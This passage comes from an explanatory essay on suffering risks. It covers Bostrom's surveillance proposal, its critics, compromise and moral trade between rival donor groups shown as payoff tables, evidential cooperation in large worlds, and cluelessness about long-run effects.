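Deterrence fails against such people, and persuading some of them to change may not help much. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would require. If the required number could lie anywhere across four orders of magnitude, each equally likely, halving the number of attackers would make a difference only about 7.5% of the time.

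He considers combining extremely effective policing with strong global governance as a general remedy. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's income. Global governance would deal with countries that refused to police their own people, and with weapons that give an advantage to whichever state strikes first.

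The system would have to exist before the black ball appeared, since there could be only hours of warning. Most of it could be built and left switched off, but Bostrom acknowledges that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if nobody intends to switch the rest on. Like Caplan, he worries that a bad world government could become permanent. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by replacing a worse one that governments would rush into during a crisis. He doesn't say whether, overall, the world should build such a system.

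Whether surveillance is worthwhile depends on how much it raises the risk of tyranny and how bad tyranny would be compared with the destruction of civilisation. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that surveillance lowers the chance that cheap weapons permanently destroy civilisation from 10% to 2%, and that the chance of permanent tyranny without surveillance is 2%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, surveillance is worthwhile as long as the chance of tyranny stays below 10%. If tyranny is ten times as bad because it would involve so much suffering, that chance must stay below 2.8%.

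The limit also depends on whether the disasters that surveillance would prevent are permanent. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or more than halves the world economy for over a decade. Civilisation could recover from many such events. If only one in ten caused a permanent loss, surveillance would prevent such a loss in 0.8% of cases instead of 8%, and the limit would be 2.8% even if tyranny were no worse than extinction. Preventing temporary disasters would still save lives, but the case for accepting a risk of permanent tyranny would be much weaker.

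### What the critics say

Hobson and Corry (2023) object in *Existential security* to treating these dangers as a matter of security. Governments use threats to national security to justify exceptional measures. Threats are usually specific and close, but risks can be distant and uncertain, so emergency powers aimed at risks may have no natural end. Hobson and Corry also argue that whoever claims to protect "humanity" gets to decide what its interests are, and they fear that a "global security elite" would extend existing inequalities between countries. They do not estimate how likely this is, but anyone proposing such a system has to explain who would control it and how others could remove them.

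Surveillance might also create some of the enemies it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković argues that totalitarianism can turn its victims against humanity. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He fears a vicious circle in which stricter policing radicalises more people and their attacks justify still stricter policing.

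A novel can illustrate this mechanism but can't show how common it is. If halving the apocalyptic residual would barely reduce the risk, as Bostrom argues, then by the same reasoning doubling it would barely increase the risk. Ćirković makes a stronger case when he proposes that researchers map which technologies lead to which others, so that people can avoid dangerous ones before anyone invents them. However, such a map could also help an attacker. He also defends Bostrom against Hobson and Corry, arguing that the measures Bostrom discusses are proportionate to the threat.

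The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

More limited measures do better on the three estimates. Governments could allow a few closely monitored companies to make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. They could also check the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous pathogens, and fund protective technologies, such as disease monitoring, before dangerous ones. These measures would not stop every black ball, but they would give a dictator much less to take over.

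### Treating the disagreement as a game

Tomasik's example of rival donors whose spending cancels out can show how much a compromise is worth. Suppose that settlers, who want humanity to spread into space, and delayers, who fear the suffering this might cause, have $10 million each. Every million dollars spent on either campaign gives its supporters 1 unit of value and takes 1 unit from the other group. Both groups also support a project to prevent conflict between AI systems, and every million dollars spent on it gives each group 0.6 units.

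| | Delayers fund the joint project | Delayers fund their campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Settlers fund the joint project | 12, 12 | −4, 16 |
| Settlers fund their campaign | 16, −4 | 0, 0 |

If both groups fund their own campaigns, their efforts cancel out and each gets 0, whereas each gets 12 if both fund the joint project. The project doesn't have to be either group's favourite. Even at 0.1 per million, each would get 2 instead of 0. But this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each group does better by funding its own campaign whatever the other does.

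Unequal budgets make a full merger harder to agree on. If the settlers have $30 million, the delayers still have $10 million, and each million spent on the project is worth 0.4 to each side, the settlers get 20 from open competition but 16 if both sides put all their money into the project. Instead, each side can put $10 million into the project while the settlers spend their other $20 million on their own campaign. The settlers then get 28, and the delayers get −12 rather than the −20 they would get from open competition.

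Tomasik argues more generally for compromise in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. He considers deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature, and animal welfarists, who want to prevent the suffering in it. If the two sides are equally strong and fight for control of the future, each has an even chance of getting everything. A compromise might preserve the landscapes and species that the ecologists value most while relieving the worst suffering. If this gave each side 80% of what it wanted, both would do better than the 50% they could expect on average from fighting, and neither would risk losing everything.

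Ord calls such exchanges *moral trade* in a 2015 paper of that name. The parties don't have to want opposite things. Someone who cares mostly about poverty might agree to stop eating meat if a vegetarian gives money to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other considers important, and both think the world is better as a result.

Ord points out that moral trade requires two kinds of trust. Each party has to believe that the other will do what it promised, and also that the other would not have done it anyway. The second is harder to check. If the delayers had already decided to drop their campaign, the settlers gave up theirs for nothing. A group could also start a harmful campaign just to win concessions for stopping it, which would turn moral trade into extortion.

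Repeated dealings can discourage each side from breaking its promises. With the payoffs in the table, the deal holds if each side can see the other's spending after one round and values the next round at least a quarter as much as the present one. It is less stable if donors can give secretly or one group expects to become much richer. New donors who never agreed to the deal can also restart the campaign it was meant to end.

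### Cooperating with distant strangers

Oesterheld gives a more speculative reason to cooperate in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). The idea is now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many beings who reason much as we do but have different values. Although they will never meet us or learn what we did, our decision to give some weight to other beings' values is evidence that those who reason like us will do the same, and some of them will then promote our values where they live.

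Suppose two players play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used at the start, and whatever one player chooses, the other has chosen the same with probability *r*. A player who cooperates can expect 3*r*, and one who defects can expect *r* + 5(1 − *r*). Cooperation has the higher expected payoff if *r* is above five sevenths, or about 71%, even though neither player's choice affects the other's.

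This conclusion depends on evidential decision theory, or another theory in which such correlations matter. Under evidential decision theory, the best act is the one that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Defecting is the better choice here under causal decision theory, where only an act's effects matter.

The main objection, from the causal theory, is that our choices can't change what happens in distant galaxies, so giving something up here in the hope of a return there is wishful thinking. Evidential theorists reply that agents who follow their theory can expect to do better in such cases. Philosophers have argued about the same question for decades in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor fills a box with money only if it expects a person to leave a second box behind. Even someone who accepts the evidential theory has to guess what distant beings value and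 how closely their decisions match ours. The ordinary reasons for compromise are enough to support most of the same behaviour.

### Norms among people who work on s-risks

In 2019 the Center on Long-Term Risk and Nick Beckstead, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, developed guidelines for discussing the long-term future. The guidelines for people focused on s-risks recommend describing pessimistic views with nuance, considering whether to stress moral uncertainty and cooperation, and anticipating misunderstandings. Beckstead's guidelines for the wider community recommend drawing attention to beliefs and priorities that matter to people concerned about s-risks. The center later extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022.

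This exchange is itself a small compromise. Each side avoids making the other's work harder, and people who care about s-risks get a better hearing than they could by calling for humanity's end. The center has also withheld much of its research because it thinks drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful. It acknowledges that this makes its progress hard for outsiders to judge.

People working on s-risks also generally reject trying to increase extinction risk, even when their own moral view seems to imply that extinction would be an improvement. Killing people violates their rights and frustrates almost everything they want. An attempt would probably fail, and could then leave a more violent world with higher s-risks. Any attempt would also destroy the trust that compromise depends on.

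Another reason is that a rule permitting sabotage over moral disagreements would also permit it over disagreements about what will happen. Two people might agree exactly on how much suffering matters but disagree about whether the future will be good. If one could justify sabotaging the other's work with a private forecast, so could everybody else.

### The objection that nobody can know the sign

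In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about long-range effects. The first is simple cluelessness. For example, almost any small act might change which children are born centuries later, but we can ignore this because we have no more reason to expect it to make things worse than better. In complex cluelessness, there are substantial reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Preventing a nuclear war looks like such a case for someone concerned about s-risks, because it makes space settlement more likely but may also leave a kinder civilisation to do the settling.

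We haven't thought of most of the ways our actions could affect the distant future, and we understand the others only roughly. In *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025), DiGiovanni argues that we therefore often have no good reason to choose one precise probability over another. In the example of rebuilding, preventing the disaster lowers the risk of astronomical suffering if the rebuilt civilisation has more than a 5.6% chance of causing such suffering. If any figure from 2% to 15% is reasonable, we can't tell from the evidence whether prevention raises or lowers that risk.

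People have to act anyway, which is a reason to use their best guess, but that guess adds little to what we knew before because the choice of average decides the answer. The midpoint of that range is 8.5%, which favours prevention. Someone who thinks in ratios would instead take the geometric mean, about 5.5%, which narrowly favours the opposite conclusion.

Another reply is to choose plans, such as keeping sadists out of power, that look good under many assumptions. This is sensible but doesn't fully answer DiGiovanni, because a plan can look good under every assumption we have considered and still do harm under one we haven't. Research has the same problem, since a discovery about s-risks could help someone who wants to cause one.

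People can also give more weight to effects they understand. A nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people within a few years, which is a strong reason to prevent it even if its effect on the distant future is unknown. This approach helps much less in judging plans whose only expected benefit is centuries away. Someone who wants to fund such a plan needs a specific reason to think it will do more good than harm, and the larger the possible stakes, the more damage the plan could do if it turns out to be harmful overall.
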